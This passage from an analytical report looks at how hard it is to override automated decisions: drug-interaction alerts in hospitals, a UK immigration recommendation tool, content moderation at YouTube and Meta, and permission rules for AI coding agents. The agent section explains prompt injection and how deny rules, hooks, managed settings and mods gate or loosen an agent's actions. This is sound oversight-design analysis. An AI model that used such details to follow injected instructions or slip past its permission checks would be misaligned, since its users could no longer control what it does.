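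|---|---|
| Passive notice | Nothing; the warning appears beside the order |
| Soft stop | Dismiss the warning |
| Required reason | Choose a reason from a list or write one |
| Second signature | Get a colleague, such as a pharmacist, to approve |
| Hard stop | Change the order, or obtain an exemption from someone else |

Studies define "soft stop" and "hard stop" inconsistently. *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders* describes a soft stop as an alert that requires a reason. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a soft stop is an alert prescribers can close without making any decision, and a hard stop is any alert they must respond to. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* reserves "hard stop" for alerts that block the order, though some of these blocks can be lifted after a call to an expert.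 One hospital's hard stop may therefore be no stricter than another's soft stop. In this report, a second signature also counts as a hard stop if the colleague can really refuse.

### The Pennsylvania trial

Strom and colleagues published the best-known trial of a nearly hard stop in 2010. The stop applied to prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The trial randomly assigned 1,971 resident doctors and nurse practitioners at two Pennsylvania hospitals to a control group or an alert group (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*). In the control group, a pharmacist telephoned clinicians who prescribed both drugs, as was already normal practice. In the alert group, the software blocked the order and displayed a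 pop-up calling the combination "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need" for the antibiotic.

Clinicians could get past the alert by calling the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems. They entered that reason for only seven alerts.

The software issued 194 alerts, and after 57% of them the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the control group, 148 orders would have triggered an alert, and clinicians abandoned 13.5% of them. Strom and Schinnar say that the alert made clinicians 88% less likely to reorder, but 88% is the reduction in the adjusted odds. Clinicians repeated 43% of orders with the alert and 86.5% without it, a reduction of about half. The alert's effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though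 the groups still differed at the end.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial early because treatment was delayed or missed for four patients in the alert group. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. In the records, the researchers found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. At the start, the board had been so sure the alert would work that it questioned whether withholding it from the control group was ethical.

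Four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered alerts is a high proportion, but we cannot tell from the trial whether the alert did more harm than good. Strom and Schinnar acknowledge that nobody had reviewed the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled. Any bleeds the alert prevented would not appear in patients' files, although delayed drugs would.

The trial's measure of success is also flawed because it would count a clinician who gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed, or one who ordered the drug again an hour later. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* deals with reordering by counting an alert as overridden if the same patient receives the identical prescription within 48 hours. It uses this definition because many doctors who had apparently accepted an alert later prescribed the same drug again.

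Demanding a response without blocking the order may achieve much less than blocking it. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010), in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, found that such an alert did no better than a passive one for orders that combined warfarin with painkillers such as ibuprofen. A 2018 systematic review by Powers and colleagues found that hard stops usually changed what clinicians did, but that some clinicians worked around them and some patients waited longer for care.

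### Three kinds of alert in one hospital

*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai that uses three levels of alert. In 2024 the hospital's software flagged 123,914 prescriptions as "irrational", meaning they broke a rule about, for example, the dose, the quantity or the condition the drug was for.

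| Level | What the doctor must do to go ahead | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Give a reason, which a pharmacist may review | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The extra effort probably explains only part of these differences, because the hospital did not assign the levels at random. The subject of the alert also mattered. Doctors gave up 68% of prescriptions flagged for dose or frequency, but only 2% of those flagged for treating the wrong condition. More than a third of all stopped prescriptions came from alerts about doses of one nasal spray, mostly for children, after pharmacists revised the rule in April. Doctors gave up 85% of those prescriptions, perhaps because the mistake was clear and easy to fix.

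Of the 25,844 prescriptions for which doctors wrote a reason, 97% went through. At that rate, requiring a reason seems to add a step for doctors more than it screens out prescriptions. Many of the reasons may have been good, but the study didn't assess them.

The pharmacists' review was also a weak barrier. When a pharmacist was online, the software sent them any prescription for which the doctor had given a reason, but issued it anyway if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists were involved in only 1.1% of the flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out. When a pharmacist disapproved, the doctor could still insist by giving another reason. Doctors did so in 60 of 220 cases, and 58 of those prescriptions were issued.

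In the other 160 cases, the doctor accepted the pharmacist's objection, and 137 of the prescriptions did not go out. So a colleague without a veto can still change many decisions by persuading the doctor.

### Do alerts help patients?

Most studies find that alerts improve prescribing, but few measure whether patients benefit. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 reported better prescribing. Studies without randomisation probably exaggerate the benefit, since 50 of the 56 found an improvement, compared with eight of the 13 randomised trials. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit.

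Alerts have a poorer record when they are meant to stop unnecessary care. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review from December 2025, 12 of 28 studies of alerts had favourable results, such as fewer needless scans or antibiotics.

### What an override rate can and cannot show

Clinicians override most of the soft alerts they see. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, reports the override rates and the share of overrides that expert reviewers later judged appropriate. The ranges in the table run from the lowest value reported by any study to the highest.

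| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risks to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

More recent figures also vary widely. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (January 2026) says that override rates for medication alerts can exceed 90%. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports a 60% override rate for an alert about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease.

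The override rate alone cannot show whether the clinicians or the alerts are at fault. Clinicians at two hospitals might each override 90% of alerts. If 90% of the overrides at the first hospital are appropriate, clinicians there are right to reject 81% of all alerts, and the hospital should fix the software. If only 30% of the overrides at the second are appropriate, clinicians there are wrongly dismissing 63% of all alerts.

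Even clinicians who override alerts unusually often can be right most of the time. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* sampled 496 overrides of drug interaction alerts by the 62 American primary care providers with the highest override rates. Reviewers judged 68% of them appropriate. The rest exposed patients to serious risks, most often a sharp fall in blood pressure. A hard stop on all these alerts would have prevented those mistakes but also blocked about two appropriate orders for every inappropriate one.

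An override also doesn't always mean that the doctor disagrees. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 alerts. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If they did so, most of the overrides followed at least part of the advice.

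Accepted alerts need checking too, since a doctor can give in to a bad one, but the necessary records may not exist. In the pilot trial behind *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* (2024), the hospital's system did not save the original order when an alert led a clinician to change it, so the researchers couldn't confirm that the original had been a mistake.

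### What causes alert fatigue?

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts, including important ones, after seeing too many that are irrelevant. It is a popular explanation for high override rates, but researchers rarely measure it. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that gave a method for measuring fatigue, which was to count alerts. Only three of the reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

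Ray and colleagues argue that fatigue is a more likely explanation if clinicians override every kind of alert at a similar rate. If the rates differ, clinicians may be reading the alerts but misjudging some of them, and the remedy would be clearer warnings rather than fewer. The researchers propose measuring fatigue as a large and lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

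*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested two possible causes of alert fatigue: overload, in which clinicians have too much work or too many uninformative alerts to sort through, and desensitisation, in which they gradually stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when they received more of them, especially when many were repeats, but newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. This supports overload more than desensitisation, although the effect of a single alert did fade within months in the Pennsylvania trial.

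Some overrides that look like fatigue may be deliberate. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) covers 2,361 alerts about painkillers for patients who process some of these drugs slowly because of their genes. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024. They overrode 60% of the alerts for patients who already had such a painkiller in their history, and the published totals imply a rate of about 4% for everyone else. Clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would not have produced such a large difference, though earlier use doesn't prove that the drug is safe for a patient.

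Other alerts deserve to be ignored. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that prompted hospital doctors to verify a patient's home medicines before pharmacists had finished their part. Another appeared by accident when an outpatient clinician opened the record. Making such alerts harder to dismiss would only waste more of clinicians' time.

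Removing weak alerts can help. In a randomised trial included in Bell and colleagues' review, nine Dutch intensive care units began showing alerts only for high-risk drug combinations, each starting at a randomly chosen time. Patients received 12% fewer of those combinations. However, four of the units had not previously used interaction alerts, so the result combines the effect of removing weak alerts with the effect of introducing alerts.

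### When only disagreement requires a reason

It can also be harder to disagree with the software than to agree with it, whatever it recommends. The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* is based on documents the campaign group obtained through freedom of information requests. The documents show that officials must explain why they reject a recommendation, but not why they accept one. Officials also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

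Both rules favour acceptance. An official who accepts a recommendation has less to write, but also less time to correct the decision if she later realises it was wrong. The training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the EU Settlement Scheme, under which EU citizens living in Britain before Brexit could apply to stay. Privacy International argues that officials with targets and backlogs will be tempted to rubber-stamp such recommendations.

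The Home Office presents IPIC as a way of organising work. It told the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, that the tool saves staff from searching for the next suitable case and gives them more time for casework. The tool's rules produce a recommendation about "what the next immigration action to be considered could be". The department says a person remains responsible for every decision. It has refused to list the recommendations the tool can make, arguing that migrants could use the list to game the system.

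If accepting a recommendation only means opening a file, the extra effort of rejecting one does little harm, and the explanations for rejections could help the department find bad rules. The extra effort matters much more if acceptance largely settles what happens to the person. Privacy International's documents show that rejection takes more work, but not how often this deters officials. Measuring that would require the rejection rate and a review of a sample of accepted recommendations.

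It is also unclear whether the extra work mainly discourages leniency. Once ICE's tool stopped recommending release, staff had to explain disagreeing with it only when they chose release. Without a list of the recommendations IPIC can make, outsiders cannot tell whether it has the same effect. Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* describes the group's August 2025 complaint to the regulator about IPIC and a second tool, used in electronic monitoring.

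### Which costs improve judgement?

Even a little effort changes which mistakes a reviewer corrects. Suppose she would spend up to ten minutes to correct a definite mistake, and thinks overriding a correct decision is as bad as leaving a mistake in place. If an override takes no time, she will use it whenever she thinks the system is more likely wrong than right. If it takes two minutes, she must be at least 60% sure the system is wrong. If it takes eight minutes, she must be at least 90% sure, so she will leave in place a decision she thinks is 85% likely to be wrong.

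A higher threshold helps if reviewers are overconfident, because it prevents some of their worst overrides. If they judge their own accuracy well, it only leaves more mistakes uncorrected. The effect also depends on how busy they are, since two minutes matter more at the end of a crowded shift.

Making an alert harder to override is more useful if justified overrides are easier than unjustified ones. The pneumonia exemption in the Pennsylvania trial worked this way. A doctor whose patient qualified could enter the reason and go ahead, while any other doctor would have had to put a false statement in the record. By contrast, the telephone call took about the same effort whether the order was urgent or careless, and a delay did the most harm when the patient needed the drug urgently. But designers can write exemptions only for situations they foresee, so a hard stop also needs someone who can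 authorise an unexpected exception quickly.

A second opinion can improve a decision if whoever gives it has time to consider the case and knows something the first person doesn't. Pharmacists often know more about drugs than the prescribing doctor, but in 30 seconds they can assess only simple problems.

Requiring doctors to give a reason for overriding an alert helps if someone checks the reasons. If a doctor promises to monitor the patient, for example, the hospital can check a few days later whether the tests took place. If nobody checks, doctors can learn which reason is quickest to select.

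The Home Office could reduce the imbalance by allowing the same time to correct either decision and asking for a reason for both. If that took too long, it could ask officials to explain a random tenth of their acceptances, which would also provide evidence about decisions that currently need no explanation. Equal paperwork may not be enough if managers clearly prefer one outcome, as with ICE's worksheets in New York.

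An organisation can test a step that makes overriding harder by comparing overrides before and after introducing it. Suppose staff override 100 decisions a month and are right about 70 of them. After the organisation starts requiring a reason, they override 40 and are right about 28. They are still right 70% of the time, so the requirement has not made them better at choosing which decisions to override. It has prevented 18 bad overrides and 42 good ones. If they had overridden 70 decisions and been right about 65, it would have prevented 25 bad overrides and only five good ones. An organisation that judged the requirement only by how much it reduced overrides would prefer the first result, even though it prevented more good overrides and fewer bad ones.

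## Can wrong removals be undone afterwards? Content moderation

Social media software often removes a post at once, and a person may restore it later. By contrast, a doctor who overrides a drug alert does so before the patient misses a dose. In content moderation, escalating a post means removing it or restricting who can see it. To de-escalate it, the author must appeal, and someone at the platform then decides.

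In principle, an appeal creates a both-flag rule, because the removal lasts only if the reviewer agrees with the software. But the rule applies only to users who appeal, and by then the removal has already had some effect.

Platforms remove posts first because there are so many of them. Meta was making about 100 million attempts a day to enforce its rules, according to the December 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program* from the Oversight Board, a body Meta set up to review decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram. Even with 99% accuracy, Meta would have made a million mistakes a day.

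### YouTube moved human review to after removal

YouTube's software normally flags videos for human reviewers, who clear millions of them every quarter. In early 2020 the pandemic kept many reviewers at home. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to let software remove many more videos without human review, rather than remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to check. It knew that some of the removals would be wrong.

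The table compares the first quarter of 2020 with the second, which was the first full quarter under the new system. The counts come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* (2020).

| | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 161,000 |
| Appeals as a share of removals | 2.7% | 2.9% |
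| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |

The success rate doubled, which suggests that the software made more mistakes than the reviewers had. It doesn't mean that half of the removals were wrong, because people who appeal are not a random sample. People who know they broke the rules have little reason to appeal, and some who did nothing wrong may not bother. If reviewers decided the appeals correctly, at least 1.4% of the removals in the second quarter were mistakes. If the other removals were wrong as often as the appealed ones, about 5.6 million videos were removed by mistake. The true number is probably between these two estimates, but appeals alone cannot narrow the range.

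Appeals also seem to have saved far fewer videos than review before removal would have. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos in an ordinary quarter, while appeals restored 161,000. The gap is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable, because people still checked some videos before removal and YouTube may not have removed everything its software flagged.

When YouTube removed a video without human review, it did not issue a strike unless it was very confident of a violation. Strikes can lead to a user losing their channel, so this policy reduced the effect of mistaken removals. By September, YouTube was bringing moderators back, MyJoyOnline reported.

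Facebook apparently made the opposite choice when its moderators went home. Tubefilter reports that Facebook's removals of suicide-related content fell by 79% and its removals for child sexual abuse fell by almost half. Whoever posted a lawful video that YouTube wrongly removed could at least complain, but much of what Facebook missed may have gone unnoticed.

### One mistake can remove every copy

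A mistake spreads much further when software applies it to every copy of an image. Meta keeps Media Matching Service banks, collections of images and videos that reviewers have already judged. The software turns each item into a string of data called a hash and looks for matching posts. Depending on the bank, it may delete a matching post, put a warning over it or leave it alone because reviewers found the item harmless. Some banks check only new uploads, while others also search old posts.

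The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) describes a mistaken removal. In September 2020, during protests after a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon, drawn like the national police crest, of three police officers beating someone. A reviewer later added the image by mistake to a bank meant for criminal organisations, although two reviewers were supposed to agree on every entry. In January 2022 the software matched the user's post to the banked image and removed it.

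Users appealed 215 removals of the cartoon and won 210 of those appeals (98%). The user whose case reached the Board had also appealed, but Meta kept the post down, saying it broke a different rule.

Each successful appeal restored one post but left the image's entry in the bank, where it kept triggering wrong removals. The reviewers had no authority over that entry. The appeals set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had taken the image out. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the resulting penalties only after the Board selected the case.

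Meta would not let the Board publish the total number of removals, saying the number did not accurately reflect the system's quality. If Facebook users appealed as rarely as YouTube users did in 2020, 215 appeals would imply more than 7,000 removals, but this is only a rough guide.

A platform can spot a bad entry with far fewer than 215 appeals. Suppose an image breaks the rules, and reviewers wrongly restore such posts 10% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, the first five appeals would all succeed only once in 100,000 cases. Reviewers looking at the same image may well make the same mistake, so the true chance is probably higher, but five straight reversals would still be a good reason to pause the entry and check it.

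Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, describes an "appeals circuit breaker" that pauses a group of matching images after a small number of successful appeals so that staff can review them again. Staff can also move a harmless image to an "ignore" bank, which protects its copies from future removal. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the circuit breaker but did not set a single deadline for correcting every bank. It refused to publish the banks' error rates, arguing that the figures could confuse people without more context.

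Correcting one company's bank may not undo a wrong removal everywhere. CDT (2022), an American digital rights group, told the Board that Meta also takes part in a hash database that several companies use to find terrorist content. If a harmless image got into a shared database, another platform could remove it even after a user had won an appeal on the first.

### Extra review for selected accounts

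Meta's cross-check programme guarantees human review before removal only to selected accounts, including those of politicians, news organisations, celebrities and business partners. When software or a reviewer decides that a post from one of these accounts breaks the rules, the post stays up while more senior staff consider it. It can go through up to five reviews in all, and the first reviewer to find no violation ends the process.

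Under this rule, extra reviews can only make removal less likely. Suppose each reviewer recognises 90% of rule-breaking posts and reviewers' errors are independent. Then 73% of those posts would come down after three reviews, the minimum for removal, and 59% after five.

The reviews were also slow. Decisions took more than five days on average, and about 12 days for posts from the United States. One took 222 days. Meta told the Board that "most views happen when content is fresh", so a post that broke the rules could reach most of its audience before anyone removed it. The footballer Neymar posted a video containing intimate images of another person without their consent, and it received 56 million views before Meta removed it more than a day later.

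In 2021 Meta began to offer extra review to other users if its software gave their posts high priority. The priority depends on factors including how likely the removal is to be a mistake, how many people the post might reach and how sensitive the topic is. But a listed account's post stays up until someone decides, while an ordinary user's post comes down after two to four days if no reviewer has got to it.

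Reviewers found no violation in about 70% to 80% of the ordinary users' posts they checked, so many of the posts they never reached were probably harmless too. That share may be smaller, because the software is designed to put likely mistakes first. For listed accounts, the share that reviewers cleared varied between 30% and 90%.

The Board concluded that cross-check served Meta's business interests more directly than human rights. Meta said that for these accounts it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of harmful posts, because of "the perception of censorship". It gave the Board no evidence that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones. A high clearance rate does not show greater accuracy, since a reviewer who clears a celebrity's post may have corrected a mistake or wanted to avoid trouble.

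In its response to the Board, Meta agreed to clear the backlog and to take at least some action on the most severe content without waiting for review. It said it already removed some of this content while a review was pending. It agreed in part to separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from those listed for business reasons. It refused to mark listed accounts publicly or let users apply for protection, because it feared people would attack those accounts or game the system. Outsiders therefore still cannot check which accounts are protected.

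### What EU law requires

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives users a right of appeal regardless of who they are, although it exempts small platforms. Article 17 requires a platform that removes or restricts a post to tell the user why and disclose any use of automation, but it does not forbid automatic removal.

Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the post was neither illegal nor against the platform's rules, the platform must reverse its decision "without undue delay". The platform may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and appropriately qualified staff must supervise the decisions, according to the text in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. Software may therefore remove a post on its own, but people must take part in deciding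 whether to restore it.

A complaint can also challenge a platform's decision not to act on a notice, according to the copy of the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman. Someone who reported a post as illegal can therefore ask the platform to reconsider leaving it up.

The word "solely" leaves the loophole that Green found in other laws, because an employee could sign off on a model's answers without reviewing them. Article 20 also sets no fixed deadline for a reversal, so a correction could come too late to help.

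These gaps matter more as platforms replace reviewers with language models. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that models had taken over about half of Meta's review requests by June 2026, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Those figures are not limited to appeals or to Europe. Meta says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

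News reports, however, suggest that Meta's moderation decisions can be hard to appeal. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that the only way to appeal a mistaken ban is often through more AI. TechRadar's *Meta deleted 20 years of one woman’s ‘digital memories’* describes a case that Meta's AI closed without letting the woman appeal. Bell (2026), in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*, reports that the Oversight Board has "due process concerns" about how Meta bans accounts.

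A platform would break the law if it let a model alone reject a complaint covered by Article 20. If an employee also signed the rejection, a regulator would need the same kind of review records that could expose hurried denials by insurers, to tell whether the employee had properly considered the complaint.

### Did Meta's 2025 changes reduce mistakes?

In January 2025 Meta set out to make fewer wrongful removals. It raised the confidence its systems needed to remove a post, and used language models to give a second opinion on some posts before removal. If the second opinion can stop a removal, this creates a both-flag rule, under which a post is removed only when both checks flag it, and the user doesn't have to appeal to get the second check. Meta also used language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when it was sure they broke no rule, according to EMARKETER's *Meta’s content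 moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*.

Meta reported in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by half, and in its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) it put the reduction at more than 75%. But Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) points out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the first figure.

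A platform can also make fewer wrongful removals by removing less, as Social Media Today notes. Meta's spam removals fell from 730 million at the end of 2024 to 366 million at the start of 2025. If the share of wrongful removals had stayed the same, their number would still have halved.

Meta has since begun to publish a better measure called precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Precision* explains that staff check samples of the posts the company acted on, so the result doesn't depend on who appeals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for that quarter. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% and 92% at the end of the first half of 2026. Meta's own staff therefore still judged roughly one removal in 12 to be a mistake.

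Precision doesn't measure how many harmful posts stayed up, so Meta estimates prevalence, the share of what users see that breaks its rules. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from about 0.15% to 0.20%, which Meta attributes to world events. The prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from about 0.10% to 0.07%, which Meta credits to language models. These figures don't show a general rise in harmful content, but comparisons with earlier periods are less reliable because Meta changed its reviewers' training during 2025, which affected how they labelled samples.

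Meta says that its newest models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees complained to the Guardian that the models miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected.

Both accounts could be true, because a more accurate first decision can leave users worse off if appeals get weaker. Suppose people wrongly removed 100 posts and appeals restored 20, so 80 stayed down. If models wrongly removed only 87 but appeals restored fewer than seven, more than 80 would stay down. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, want Meta to publish its test results. Those results would be more useful alongside the share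 of wrongful removals that Meta later corrects and how long corrections take.

### When is restoring a post enough?

On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, at the height of a day of action that encouraged early voting. Wallace reports that the account was back after about 90 minutes, although its administrators could not use it for several hours. The correction was quick but came after the hours that mattered most. The Colombian cartoon was offline for much longer, about a month, but only three people had viewed that copy in the 16 months before its removal.

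Slow review does similar damage whether a platform has wrongly removed a post or left a harmful one up. Suppose a post gets half of its views in the first six hours, half of the rest in the next six, and so on. If review takes a day, a new post that was wrongly removed loses about 94% of its views, and a harmful post left up gets about 94% of its views before staff remove it. If review takes two hours, both figures fall to about 21%.

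A faster review therefore helps whether the platform shows or hides posts by default. Whether to hide a post until it is reviewed depends on how likely it is to break the rules and how much harm it would do. If 80% of the posts in a queue are harmless, hiding them all makes sense only if showing a harmful post is more than four times as bad as hiding a harmless one. Intimate images posted without consent would easily meet that test, but a rude cartoon about the police would not.

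During Brazil's presidential election in October 2026, Meta told the electoral court that people would review any automatic restriction on the campaigns' ad accounts within two hours, according to Wallace. Doing the same for every user would take far more reviewers, and the cross-check lists show that prominent users tend to benefit when a company rations review.

This comparison assumes that someone reviews the post whether it was removed or left up. In practice, a removed post is usually reviewed again only if its author appeals. She has a strong reason to do so, and platforms normally tell her about the removal. The victim of a post that stays up may not know it exists. If she finds it, she first has to report it and then challenge the platform's refusal to act. The Oversight Board describes a case in which a user appealed Meta's decision to leave up a post with a video of an armed group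 in Colombia. Meta removed the post only after the Board brought the appeal to its attention.

European law narrows this gap but may not close it. Under the Digital Services Act, someone whose post is removed can complain whether the platform removed it as illegal or for breaking its own rules. A notice has to allege that a post is illegal, so someone who objects only that it breaks the platform's rules may have no equal right to complain. Platforms could offer the same appeal to people who report posts, but reviewers would then also have to sort through appeals from users who merely dislike a post. Meta could also check a random sample of the reports it rejects, as it already does with removals, and take down the harmful posts it finds without waiting for the victim to appeal.

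## Who may loosen a rule? Permission systems for AI agents

A platform can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a user may be unable to reverse the mistake when an AI agent wrongly sends an email or deletes the only copy of a file. Agent software therefore makes its main checks before an action, as drug alerts do.

An AI agent is a language model connected to a program, called a harness, that acts on the model's output. The model only produces text. To run a command, read a file or open a web page, it writes a structured request known as a tool call. The harness decides whether to carry out the request and sends back the result. Joshi (2026) calls the model's reply "a request, not a decision" in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, a catalogue of harness design choices.

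Agents need permissions because they often work with the user's own files and logins. A model may misunderstand its task, or follow instructions that a stranger has hidden in a web page, an attack known as prompt injection. The task rarely sets a clear limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that a request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but doesn't set a boundary that software can check.

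A typical permission rule allows an action, makes the agent ask first, or denies the action. Here, escalating an action means moving it from allow to ask or from ask to deny. A person de-escalates by approving an action after a prompt or by adding a rule that removes the prompt.

### How Claude Code decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, according to its documentation. The first match decides the outcome. A more specific rule gets no priority, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

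The settings below show the effect. "Bash" is the tool that runs typed commands, and an asterisk stands for any text.

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)", "Bash(aws s3 ls)"],
    "ask":   ["Bash(git clean *)"],
    "deny":  ["Bash(aws *)", "Read(./secrets/**)"]
  }
}
```

The first allow rule covers a project's tests, and the second covers a command that lists files stored in Amazon's cloud. The ask rule covers a command that deletes untracked files. The table applies to Manual mode, in which Claude Code asks before running most commands that no rule covers.

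| Tool call | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `npm test` | Runs | An allow rule matches |
| `git clean -f` | Asks | An ask rule matches |
| `aws s3 ls` | Blocked | The broad deny rule comes before the narrow allow rule |
| `npm test && npm publish` | Asks | No rule allows the second part |
| `npm test && aws s3 ls` | Blocked | A deny rule matches the second part |
| Read `secrets/key.txt` | Blocked | A deny rule matches |

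The allow rule for `aws s3 ls` has no effect because the broad deny rule overrides it. To make it work, the author would have to delete the deny rule, and Claude Code would then ask before running other `aws` commands instead of blocking them. To keep those blocked, the author would have to deny each one individually and might overlook some.

The last two commands each join two actions. One forbidden part blocks the whole command, which is an either-flags rule. A command runs without a prompt only if every part is permitted, so longer commands produce more prompts. If each part had a 95% chance of being on the approved list, independently of the others, a five-part command would run without a prompt only 77% of the time.

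Claude Code also applies file rules more broadly when they deny access than when they allow it. If a link in one folder points to a file in another, an allow rule applies only if it matches both the link's location and the file's, while a deny rule applies if it matches either. A deny rule for `secrets/**` covers folders named `secrets` at any depth below the current directory, but an allow rule with the same pattern covers only the one directly inside the current directory.

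Joshi explains why a harness should not read commands the same way when approving them as when refusing them. To approve a command safely, it must determine exactly what the command will do. To refuse dangerous commands reliably, it must also catch ones that only might be dangerous. Joshi therefore favours a strict reading for approvals and a looser one for refusals, though this causes extra prompts for unusual but harmless commands.

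### Hooks and exceptions

A hook is a check that the user writes and the harness runs before each action. One Anthropic example blocks commands that would delete whole folders. A hook can stop an action that an allow rule permits, and it can skip the prompt for many actions that no rule covers. But even if a hook approves an action, Claude Code still blocks it if a deny rule forbids it and still prompts the user if an ask rule matches.

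Deny rules have documented exceptions. Someone who blocks every file ending in `.env` can exempt `sample.env` later in the same list, but an exemption in one settings file cannot cancel a denial in another. In effect, whoever controls a rule's settings file can make an exception to it.

The other exception is mods, which are add-ons that users install. A mod can approve what a deny rule refuses, unless the organisation manages the machine's settings or the user signs in with a Team or Enterprise account, in which case it cannot by default. An individual who installs a mod may therefore be letting its developer loosen rules that hooks cannot.

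### Settings that members cannot loosen

An organisation can send managed settings to its members' computers through an Anthropic administration console or its own device-management software. Members cannot override a managed permission rule, even with a command-line option. They can normally add their own restrictions, so the organisation sets a minimum level of caution.

Administrators can even prevent users from tightening the rules. According to Anthropic's settings reference, one managed setting makes Claude Code ignore all permission rules from users and projects, including deny rules. A single list of rules is easier to audit, but a user's deny rule for a sensitive folder that the administrators didn't know about would have no effect.

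A downloaded project can also contain permission rules. Claude Code applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately because they can only restrict the agent. It applies the allow rules only after the user has seen them and agreed to trust the folder. A stranger who publishes a project can therefore tighten the agent's permissions without the user's consent, but needs that consent to loosen them.

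Under this arrangement, wrongly blocked actions accumulate as false alarms do in a chain of escalate-only reviewers. Suppose the organisation, the project, the user and a hook each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, and their mistakes are independent. Together they block 7.8%. Because none of the four can lift another's block, eliminating one's mistakes entirely would only reduce that figure to 5.9%.

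### Older systems in which denial wins

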